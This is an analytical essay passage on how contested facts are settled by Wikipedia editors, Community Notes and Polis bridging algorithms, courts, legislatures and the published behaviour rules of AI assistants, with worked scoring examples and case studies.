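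Wales would have done better to apply his own 2003 test. The editors had strong sources. That September a UN commission of inquiry had concluded that Israel was committing genocide. The International Association of Genocide Scholars had passed a resolution saying the same with 86% of the votes, although only about 28% of its members took part. But it was also easy to name scholars who rejected the charge, such as the historians Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf, and the International Court of Justice hadn't ruled on it. Much of the argument was about whether Israel intended to destroy Palestinians as a group, as the legal definition requires, and people can judge intent differently from the same record. Rejection of the charge was therefore at least a significant-minority view, so the article should have attributed the finding of genocide to those who had made it. Wales's proposed sentence was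 flawed too, because it didn't show which view was more common among specialists.

Many editors criticised Wales, and in December the opening still stated the charge as fact. That month the American Muslim civil rights group CAIR (2025) and 42 other organisations opposed his intervention. They called him unfit to comment because he had described himself as a strong supporter of Israel and accepted a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. Those are reasons to check his argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

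Both sides kept up the pressure in 2026. In January 2025, the Arbitration Committee had banned eight editors from the subject for their conduct, six of them seen as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli. The main complaint in ADL's *Damage Done* (2026), published in October, is that banned editors' work remains unreviewed. The lack of review is to be expected, since the committee doesn't rule on content. The ADL also identified 19 active accounts that it says are shaping how Wikipedia presents Israel and Hamas, according to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026).

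A month later, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) accused the ADL and others of trying to expose and intimidate editors. Tech for Palestine isn't a neutral observer either, since a 2024 investigation by the news site *Jewish Insider* found that a group of its members had coordinated edits. Both organisations can draw attention to particular edits, but other people must check them against the sources.

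Intimidation could also change articles by driving editors away. *Battle for a soul* (Bri and Smallbones, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has been expanding its human rights team to protect volunteers. If editors on one side leave because they fear for their jobs or safety, the other side will win more votes without finding better sources.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025. Musk had complained in a post, cited in Molly White's newsletter, that Wikipedia was "overly controlled by mainstream media". xAI's model Grok writes Grokipedia's articles, although many of the first ones closely followed Wikipedia's. At launch, readers could suggest corrections but couldn't edit the text. Replacing editors with a model avoids votes and edit wars, but the model still has to choose sources, and xAI influences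 that choice through training and instructions. In late 2025 Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech found that Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. A reader who objects to a source on Wikipedia can usually find out who added it, read any arguments about it and challenge it on the talk page.

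## Algorithms that look for agreement across opposing groups

When Wikipedia editors vote, the larger side usually wins. Bridging is meant to prevent this. It ranks content by approval from people who usually disagree with each other, so a group can't win just by being large.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. A volunteer writes a short note correcting or explaining a post, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If the note's score is high enough, everyone who sees the post also sees the note. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so one political camp could get a note shown by supplying most of the raters. Twitter announced a switch to bridging on 3 March 2022 (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri,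 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

### How Community Notes scores a note

The algorithm tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

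| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Overall mean | How favourable ratings are in general |
| Rater intercept | How generous this rater is |
| Rater factor | Where the rater stands on a line between two opposing viewpoints |
| Note factor | How strongly the note appeals to one end of that line |
| Note intercept | How helpful people find the note once the other terms are accounted for |

The note intercept is the note's score. The software estimates raters' factors from their past ratings, without data on how they vote in elections. It places people who like the same notes close together, and the resulting scale roughly matches the political left-right spectrum. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor is positive when the two are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

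Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and raters in camp A have a factor of 1 while those in camp B have a factor of −1. Two notes get 100 ratings each.

| | Helpful in camp A | Helpful in camp B | Helpful overall | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note one | 97 of 97 | 0 of 3 | 97% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note two | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 96% | 0 | 0.46 |

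For note one, the prediction must be 1 in camp A and 0 in camp B. If i is the note intercept and f the note factor, then 0.5 + i + f = 1 and 0.5 + i − f = 0, so i is 0 and f is 0.5. The factor explains all of the note's support. Note two averages 0.96 in both camps, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.46. A majority vote would rank note one first, but bridging scores note two much higher.

A note needs approval from both camps to score well. If all 100 raters came from camp A and liked a note, the ratings alone couldn't show whether it was helpful or just pleased that camp. The algorithm deals with this by penalising large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors. It therefore attributes most of the support to the factor, and the note's intercept is only about 0.08.

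The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings that add nothing to its score. The penalty therefore multiplies the score of a note with k real ratings by roughly k/(k + 9). Note two's score of 0.46 becomes 0.42 with 100 ratings and 0.32 with 20.

In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40. X's main scoring model still used that threshold in 2026 and also required a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Note two would need about 60 ratings to pass. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model, which can approve notes with fewer ratings. A note can appear and then vanish because its score changes as new ratings arrive (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026), but its status becomes permanent after two weeks.

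### How Polis scores a statement

Polis, a tool for large public discussions, uses a simpler formula. Participants submit statements and vote on each other's, and the software sorts them into groups that tend to vote alike. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, it then estimates each group's support for a statement as

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results across groups. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted and stop the first few votes from moving it too far.

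| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone together | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement one | 100 of 100 | 2 of 20 | 85% | 101/102 × 3/22 ≈ 0.14 |
| Statement two | 70 of 100 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 71/102 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement one is more popular overall, but statement two has the higher bridging score. Because the formula multiplies the groups' levels of support, enthusiasm in one group can't offset low support in another, so 20 people can block something that 100 others all want.

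The result depends on how the software draws the groups. If it put all 120 people in one group, statement one would win by 0.84 to 0.70. The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four, so scores from different discussions aren't comparable.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans how an AI model should behave. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the software found two opinion groups. Anthropic turned statements with broad support in both groups into principles and trained a model on them. It left out statements that divided the groups, such as the claim that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights.

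Each statement received only about 34 votes on average, which isn't many for estimating support in two groups. The exercise was a reasonable way to find principles that most participants could accept. It also identified some points where they disagreed, but it couldn't show what a model should do about them.

### Accuracy, sharing and delay

Bridging did better than the 84% rule in Twitter's own tests. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans also found the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about three. But Twitter had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. In a new survey in April 2022, bridging notes reduced agreement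 by 26%.

Notes that pass are usually accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. In a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, medical professionals judged about 97% of the notes they examined on that subject to be entirely accurate. Notes on other subjects may be less reliable because vaccines have been studied unusually well.

People also share a post less once it has a note. When Twitter showed notes to a random subset of users, those users were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that attaching a note reduced later reposts by 46%, and Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Both of these later studies compared posts without randomly assigning notes, so their estimates are less certain.

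Most notes arrive too late to reduce a post's total reach by much. Laprevotte reports that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and earlier studies found that about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note appeared. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of total engagement.

X showed 91,670 of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, or about 11%. Disagreement between camps is only one reason the rest didn't appear. Laprevotte looked at notes that had passed every check in X's main model except that their intercept was too low, and found that about a third would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. The lack of a note therefore doesn't show that a claim is contested, because often a note was proposed but few people rated it.

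Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already shown. In a test on past data, adding this rule to X's system would have shown 39% more notes. When X asked randomly chosen users to rate notes, 86% of ratings on the additional notes were "helpful", compared with 91% for those X had shown. But under the rule, five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted shown, up from 4.0%.

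### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, although people still rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. AI writers helped raise the number of notes shown daily by 86% in about a year. People remain important, since 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI-proposed note.

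Researchers at MIT tested their own AI writer for three months. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, with the smallest difference among right-leaning raters. Yet X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 versus 0.18.

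These studies measure success by approval, which isn't the same as accuracy. X trains its AI writer partly on what raters have liked before. Another model deletes the writer's notes if they look unlikely to pass, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but if one camp dislikes an accurate note, the model could delete it before most raters see it.

### Meta's version

Meta adopted X's approach in 2025, when it ended its American fact-checking programme. Meta has reported publishing 6% of proposed notes. By September 2026 it had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and more than 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that such totals are little evidence of whether the notes programme works.

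A better test is whether notes appear on posts already known to be false. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as under the fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's. The low share on Instagram and Meta's higher daily total can both be right, because volunteers may be writing notes on different posts from the ones professionals would choose. In the 2026 midterm elections, Meta's notes appeared on politicians' posts but weren't always fact-checks (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but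 weren’t always fact checks*).

### What agreement between camps shows

A high bridging score means that a claim is uncontested among the people who rated it. It doesn't mean that the claim is true.

Suppose a note accurately says that humans are warming the planet, and one camp likes it while the other rejects it. The factor term accounts for the support, so the note scores badly. A note calling climate change a hoax would score badly for the same reason. Bridging can't distinguish the two notes because it uses a form of the behavioural criterion that counts camps instead of people. Wojcik and colleagues recognised that the system might fail on divisive political topics and work well only on trivial ones, but they said that in practice it had produced high-quality notes on contentious subjects.

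Agreement between opposing groups is good evidence against a bias that only one side has, but it doesn't protect against errors both sides share. For example, a note repeating the old advice to delay giving children peanuts would probably have appealed to left and right alike, and it could have linked to a respected medical body.

X also places viewpoints on a single scale, "to avoid overfitting", according to documentation quoted in *Two Fault Lines* (2026). This suits a country where most disputes follow party lines, but elsewhere people may be divided by religion, language and caste at once. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that a misleading note about a minority could pass because the majority groups agree on it.

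Coordinated raters can also distort the result. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by X staff, found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the threshold. X has since added defences. Some campaigns simply ask for votes. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had been rated helpful within about three hours but lost that status about a day later. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the channel's subscribers were responsible.

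### The defenders' reply

Defenders answer that bridging was never meant to decide what is true. The Community Notes team wanted corrections that people would accept from each other. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, a team member recalls that COVID-19 was a useful example during the design, because they wanted notes on polarising topics that people who normally disagree would find helpful. A correction does little good if its audience dismisses it, and in a 2019 survey about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side.

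This argument has some force, but the warning labels that Martel and Rand studied also worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers, though less well.

Defenders can also point out that people who disagree on a large question often agree on smaller ones. Two people with opposite views on immigration may both accept that a photograph of a crowded border was taken in another country. Bridging suits such claims well. When it finds no agreement, it shows nothing, which is often better than showing a false correction. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately accepted missing some good notes in order to show fewer bad ones.

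X also publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can look for flaws. Selvam and colleagues relied on this to find the weakness they reported. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release similar data, but hadn't done so when the board published its opinion in March 2026.

Together, these replies make a good case for using bridging to choose notes, but not for treating a missing note as a sign that informed people disagree.

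Some fact-checkers want to combine the two systems. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested to the Oversight Board that Meta could approve certified fact-checkers' notes automatically or give their ratings more weight. Some accurate notes would then appear even when the camps disagree. But this would also bring back the dispute over which fact-checkers to trust, which Meta had hoped to avoid by letting users decide.

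## Courts and legislatures as judges of disputed facts

A judge has to decide a disputed question, while historians can leave one open for decades and Community Notes shows nothing when there is no agreement. If a woman sues a drug company over an injury and the judge refuses to rule, she gets no compensation, just as if she had lost.

Courts therefore fix in advance who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In most civil cases, the person suing must show that her claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The threshold for stating an answer plainly, A/(A + H), explains the difference. In an ordinary civil case, a mistaken award harms the defendant about as much as a mistaken refusal harms the person suing, so the threshold is 50%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than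 for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

Losing a case doesn't show that a claim is false. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, and a civil jury found him responsible for the same deaths in 1997. Even if the juries had heard identical evidence, both verdicts could have been correct, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil judgment.

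### Facts that nobody has to prove

Judicial notice lets a judge accept a fact without evidence. Under the federal rule, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article II. Judicial Notice (Rule 201)*, the fact must not be "subject to reasonable dispute". A fact qualifies if people in the area generally know it or if anyone can check it in a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". A calendar, for instance, shows what day of the week a contract was signed. The rule resembles the epistemic criterion because only a reasonable dispute prevents a judge from accepting a fact this way.

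In a civil case, the jury must accept a fact that the judge has judicially noticed. In a criminal case, the jury may decline to accept it, as the model instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *Judicial Notice* states.

Rule 201 covers only facts about the particular case, such as whether it was dark when two cars crashed. Judges also rely on general facts to interpret the law, such as whether segregated schools harm children. No rule of evidence governs their use of these "legislative facts", as North Dakota Courts explains in a note on its own version of the rule. Judges can therefore rely on studies that nobody has tested through cross-examination, even on some of the largest questions.

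### Which experts a jury may hear

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court in Washington, D.C. refused to admit an early lie detector test because the method hadn't gained "general acceptance" in its field. Many American courts adopted this standard, which relies on a form of expert consensus.

The Supreme Court replaced *Frye*'s general-acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their sons' birth defects. A judge now considers whether the expert's theory is testable and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether the field accepts it. In 1985, a judge would probably have excluded Marshall and Warren's evidence that bacteria cause ulcers under *Frye*, but could have admitted it under the *Daubert* test because their methods were sound.

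But *Daubert* requires judges to understand those methods. When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges in 2001, only about one in twenty could clearly explain what it means for a theory to be falsifiable.

Judges also applied the standard unevenly, according to RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*. A clearer version of the rule took effect in December 2023 after six years of work, which the rules committee's reporter describes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). The party calling an expert must now show that the testimony is "more likely than not" based on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who passes this test may testify before the jury but may still be wrong.

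The committee was especially concerned about forensic experts. In a proposed note, quoted in William & Mary's *2023 Amendment*, it warned them against claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty". Courts had for decades accepted testimony that overstated what hair comparisons could prove. In 2015, the FBI admitted that its examiners had given such testimony in 257 of 268 trials it had reviewed.

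### Four rulings

In each of these cases, the court answered a narrower question than the one people were arguing about in public.

| Case | Public argument | Question for the court |
|---|---|---|
| *Mermelstein* (1981) | Did the Nazis murder Jews in gas chambers? | Did a man suing over a reward have to prove it? |
| *Kitzmiller* (2005) | Did living things evolve, or did someone design them? | Had a school board promoted religion? |
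| Autism test cases (2009–10) | Do vaccines cause autism? | Had these families shown that vaccines probably caused their children's autism? |
| *Perinçek* (2015) | Was the killing of Armenians from 1915 genocide? | Could Switzerland punish a man for denying it? |

In 1980 the Institute for Historical Review, a group of Holocaust deniers in California, offered Mel Mermelstein $50,000 for proof that Jews had been gassed at Auschwitz. Mermelstein had survived the camp and said he had seen his mother and two sisters driven into a gas chamber. He applied for the reward and, when the institute didn't pay, sued for $17 million, Newsday reports.

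On 9 October 1981 Judge Thomas Johnson took judicial notice, under a California rule similar to Rule 201, that Jews "were gassed to death" at Auschwitz in the summer of 1944. The defendants settled in 1985 for $90,000 and an apology, according to court documents compiled by Ed Overman.

In a related case in 1991, their lawyer asked another judge to reconsider. He said historians were still studying the subject, and compared it to the number of Jupiter's moons, which old encyclopedias get wrong. The judge asked him for a new fact, and he had none. The comparison does show why judicial notice should stay open to revision, but astronomers changed the number because they found more moons.

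Deniers could complain that Johnson never tested the evidence. A London court did in 2000, in a suit the writer David Irving had brought against the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier. English law required her side to prove that what she had written was true. After a trial of about two months, the judge found that no fair-minded historian would seriously doubt that the Nazis had gassed people at Auschwitz on a large scale.

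In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, ordered biology teachers to read out a statement that evolution "is not a fact" and to mention a book on intelligent design. Eleven parents sued in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, arguing that the policy established a religion, which the US Constitution forbids. Judge John E. Jones of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania agreed in his 2005 opinion. He found that the board had consulted no scientists and that most members who voted for the policy had never known precisely what intelligent design was.

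Jones also ruled that intelligent design isn't science, though he took "no position" on whether it is true. One reason was that it relies on supernatural causes, which scientists can't test. Another was that biologists had refuted its main argument against evolution. The biochemist Michael Behe had claimed that some systems, such as blood clotting, couldn't have evolved because they stop working if any part is missing. But whales and dolphins lack one of the parts he listed, and their blood still clots. Behe had also written that science would never explain how the immune system evolved. A lawyer cross-examining him showed him 58 research papers and nine books on the subject, and he said they weren't "good enough".

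The evidence about clotting is more useful than the definition of science. After a similar case in Arkansas in 1982, Laudan argued that creationists do make testable claims, and that the best objection is that those claims have failed the tests. Jones could have decided the case on the board's religious purpose alone, but he also ruled on whether intelligent design is science, hoping to prevent another long trial.

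His ruling binds only one federal district, as Education Week (2005) notes. No higher court reviewed it, because voters had already replaced the board and the new members didn't appeal. The ruling also left people free to study and debate intelligent design. Many Americans still reject evolution.

Families who claim compensation for a vaccine injury go to a special US court, where officials called special masters decide their cases. If the injury is on an official list and began soon enough after the vaccination, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the family must show that it probably did. Autism isn't on the list, so the families in the autism test cases had to show this.

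The court had about 5,000 autism claims pending, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, so it heard six test cases. Three families blamed the MMR vaccine combined with thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and three blamed thimerosal alone; all six lost. Special Master George Hastings found the evidence in Michelle Cedillo's case "overwhelmingly contrary" to the family's claims, according to CIDRAP's *US court rejects vaccines-autism link*. He wrote that another was "not a close case" (quoted in Singer, 2010, *Vaccine Court Denies All Three “Thimerosal Causes Autism” Test Cases*).

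The Cedillos relied partly on a laboratory that had reported measles virus in Michelle's gut. A government expert, Stephen Bustin, had examined the laboratory's records. The virus carries its genes as RNA, which the laboratory's test can't detect until a chemical step copies it into DNA. Bustin testified that the laboratory had got positive results even without that step, which a reader of the published study couldn't have known. He concluded that the test must have been detecting contamination.

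Cedillo lost her appeal in 2010, but Drug & Device Law (2010), a blog by defence lawyers, acknowledges that the appeal court ruled on the facts of her case and didn't reject the whole theory. Parents of other children can therefore learn more from the studies the special masters examined than from the verdicts.

The Turkish politician Doğu Perinçek said in Switzerland in 2005 that the Armenian genocide was an "international lie". He accepted that massacres had taken place but denied that they were genocide. A Swiss court relied on official statements, expert reports and textbooks when it fined him under a law against denying genocide. A second court treated the Swiss Parliament's view as conclusive. The country's highest court rejected that reasoning and relied on a general consensus, especially among historians, that the massacres were genocide.

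The European Court of Human Rights (2015) ruled by ten votes to seven that Perinçek's conviction had violated his freedom of expression. The majority said it had no authority to decide whether the killings were genocide. It found that Perinçek had spoken on a matter of public interest, hadn't called for hatred, and was discussing events from 90 years earlier that had no direct link to Switzerland.

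The same court had repeatedly allowed states to punish Holocaust denial. The majority explained that this was because denial in countries such as Germany and Austria, which had lived through Nazism, always implied anti-Semitism and hostility to democracy, and "not so much" because the Holocaust is a clearly established fact. This is a better reason than the falsity of the claim, since people often say false things about history without threatening anyone. But it makes whether a state may punish denial depend on the country. Judge Angelika Nußberger, who agreed only that Switzerland had followed a flawed procedure, thought any country should be free to pass such a law out of solidarity with victims, provided it made clear which events the law covered.

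The seven dissenters called the Armenian genocide a "clearly established historical fact", a view most genocide scholars share. Yet even they wrote that the case wasn't about historical truth. Anyone who cites the judgment as evidence that there was no genocide has misread it.

### Laws about history

Legislatures can declare a question closed without hearing any evidence. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 makes it a crime to deny the Nazi crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal was set up to judge. In 2001 parliament passed laws recognising the Armenian genocide and declaring slavery a crime against humanity. In 2005 it told schools to acknowledge the "positive role" of the French presence overseas, especially in North Africa. This provision closed a question prematurely, and the government removed it a year later.

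In December 2005, 19 prominent historians called for the repeal of parts of all four laws, arguing that neither parliament nor the courts should define historical truth. They were partly reacting to a lawsuit against Olivier Pétré-Grenouilleau, a historian of the slave trade who had said the trade wasn't genocide. One of the 19, Pierre Vidal-Naquet, had lost his parents at Auschwitz and spent years refuting Holocaust deniers.

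Defenders of the Gayssot Act replied that it restrains deniers, not historians. It hasn't stopped historians from correcting details, such as the number of people killed at Auschwitz, which they now put at about 1.1 million instead of the old Soviet figure of four million. The lawsuit against Pétré-Grenouilleau shows that the danger to historians is greater when laws cover more events or use vaguer terms. France's Constitutional Council has made a similar distinction. In 2012 it struck down a law against denying the Armenian genocide, but in 2016 it upheld the Gayssot Act.

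European countries still disagree about whether to punish people for denying historical events. In 2015, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom had no such law, while others punished denial of the Holocaust, of communist crimes or of any genocide. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that countries shouldn't penalise opinions about historical facts.

### Laws about science

Some statutes set rules for how agencies use evidence. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists later criticised the ban for making no exception for tiny risks. But how much risk to accept is a question of values, and legislators are entitled to answer it.

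North Carolina's legislature went further in 2012, when it barred the state's coastal agency from setting a rate of sea-level rise for its regulations until 2016. Two years earlier, a state panel of scientists had advised planners to prepare for about a metre of rise by 2100, and coastal developers had objected. Delaying the use of an estimate did not change how much the sea would rise. Legislators could reasonably have decided instead that protecting the coast cost too much.

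The same thing could happen to vaccines and autism. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has suggested adding autism to the list of presumed vaccine injuries, according to KFF Health News' *Inside the High-Stakes Battle Over Vaccine Injury Compensation*. Families could then win compensation without proving that a vaccine caused the condition, even though the scientific evidence would be the same. The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026) warns that the compensation programme would collapse if even 2 to 5 percent of profoundly autistic children became eligible.

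### The Supreme Court on expertise

For 40 years, American courts usually accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges must still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, but some questions involve both law and science. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of deciding when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law about medicines. The day before the *Loper Bright* decision, the court issued an opinion on air pollution that confused nitrogen oxides with nitrous oxide (laughing gas), an error it later corrected.

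In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for minors seeking gender transition. Major American medical associations supported access to these treatments, while reviews in England and Sweden had found the evidence for them weak. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that there were fierce scientific debates about the treatments and left the decision to elected legislators.

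In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, which aims to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a state can't "enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech" (Bloomberg Government, *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling*, 2026). The decision covers only talk therapy. Colorado must now show a compelling reason to restrict this speech (Skinner-Thompson, *The Court’s Conversion Therapy Decision Endangers LGBTQ+ Youth*, 2026). CAFE reports that the case went back to a lower court to apply that test, and quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's warning that treatments given through speech might become "effectively unregulatable".

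Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* accuses the court of treating the same level of medical consensus in opposite ways, depending on which outcome it prefers. Another explanation is that the court applied different legal tests, which work like burdens of proof. Tennessee only had to show a rational basis for its law, so medical uncertainty helped the state. Colorado was restricting speech and faced a much stricter test, under which uncertainty hurts the state. Critics can still argue that the justices chose the wrong tests, as the dissenters in both cases did. A parent can't learn from either ruling whether a treatment works.

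In March 2026, a district court temporarily blocked the CDC's new childhood vaccine schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. A preliminary order like this doesn't establish which schedule is medically better.

### How much a ruling is worth as evidence

A ruling settles the dispute between the parties and determines what officials may do. Dover's schools had to stop reading students the statement on intelligent design, and the Cedillos received no compensation. Whether life evolved or vaccines cause autism has to be judged on the evidence, which existed before the trials and which researchers can add to afterwards.

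A judge's findings can be good evidence about a factual question. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the evidence, and they can make a witness answer questions that he could ignore when writing for a journal. The judge also has to publish reasons, so a biologist can check what Judge Jones wrote about blood clotting in Kitzmiller v. Dover. Appeals are a weaker check on facts, because higher courts mostly review the law and usually accept the trial judge's findings.

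Cross-examination works only if both sides are competent and trying to win. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck. The state said she was "feeble-minded" and likely to have children who were too. Her lawyer, a former director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, called no witnesses. Buck's daughter, whom the state's witnesses had judged abnormal as a baby, later made her school's honour roll. Geneticists abandoned the theory behind the case long ago, but the Supreme Court has never formally overruled the decision.

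## How AI assistants sort settled questions from contested ones

An AI assistant decides within seconds whether to state an answer or describe a dispute, and the user usually sees only the result. Several developers publish rules for this decision in their behaviour specifications, documents that set out how their models should act.

### The written rules

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to answer factual questions from the evidence and to take no side on most moral ones, with an exception for grave violations of human rights. When a topic has several perspectives, models were to give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

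Widely accepted views don't always have strong evidence behind them. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 37% of Americans said that God created humans in their present form, a view with almost no scientific support. A model that weighted views by public acceptance would give creationism more than a third of an answer about human origins. Weighting by evidence would give it almost nothing, and averaging the two would give it nearly a fifth. OpenAI presumably wanted models to give creationism almost no space, because its rule for factual questions favours the answer with the strongest scientific support. But it gave no similar guidance for mixed questions, and it didn't explain whether "acceptance" means acceptance by experts, the public or people in the user's own country.

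One of OpenAI's sample answers, on whether to tax the wealthy more, shows what can go wrong with a mixed question. It includes opponents' claim that higher taxes could lead rich people and companies to move their wealth abroad, but gives no evidence for or against it. Researchers can study how much wealth moves when taxes rise, and their findings would help a reader more than hearing that some people worry about it.

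OpenAI also warned models against false neutrality. A model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should say yes and not call the question complex. Nobody disputes that answer, so the example doesn't show how a model should respond when some people wrongly dispute the answer to a question.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model shouldn't adopt a perspective merely because the user seems likely to want to hear it. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

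Anthropic relies more on consensus. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues want the company's Claude models to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Agreement can therefore settle a moral question without a special exception for human rights. But they don't specify whose agreement counts. For example, climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but the American public is divided.

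They also want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position. In 2000, these two instructions would have conflicted over the advice to keep peanuts from infants. Medical authorities agreed on the advice, so the consensus rule didn't require another perspective, but the evidence was weak and a well-calibrated answer would have included that caveat. Following the evidence gives the better result here, but it requires the model to judge that evidence better than the paediatricians did.

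Some questions take a disputed practice for granted. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude may explain the card without discussing whether tarot can predict anything, since the user and Claude both understand what kind of answer this is. Askell and colleagues urge more care with alternative medicine, where answering the same way could lead someone to skip a treatment that works.

Constantin notes that Microsoft also published a rulebook in September 2026. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app bar medical information that could cause serious harm and conflicts with scientific or medical consensus or evidence-based practice. Like OpenAI's wording, this doesn't cover what to do when the evidence conflicts with the consensus.

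### The American order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The models must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That December, the White House budget office's memo M-26-04 told agencies which documents to request from developers, such as model cards, which describe how a model works and how it performed in tests. It also told agencies to give users a way to report answers that break the rules.

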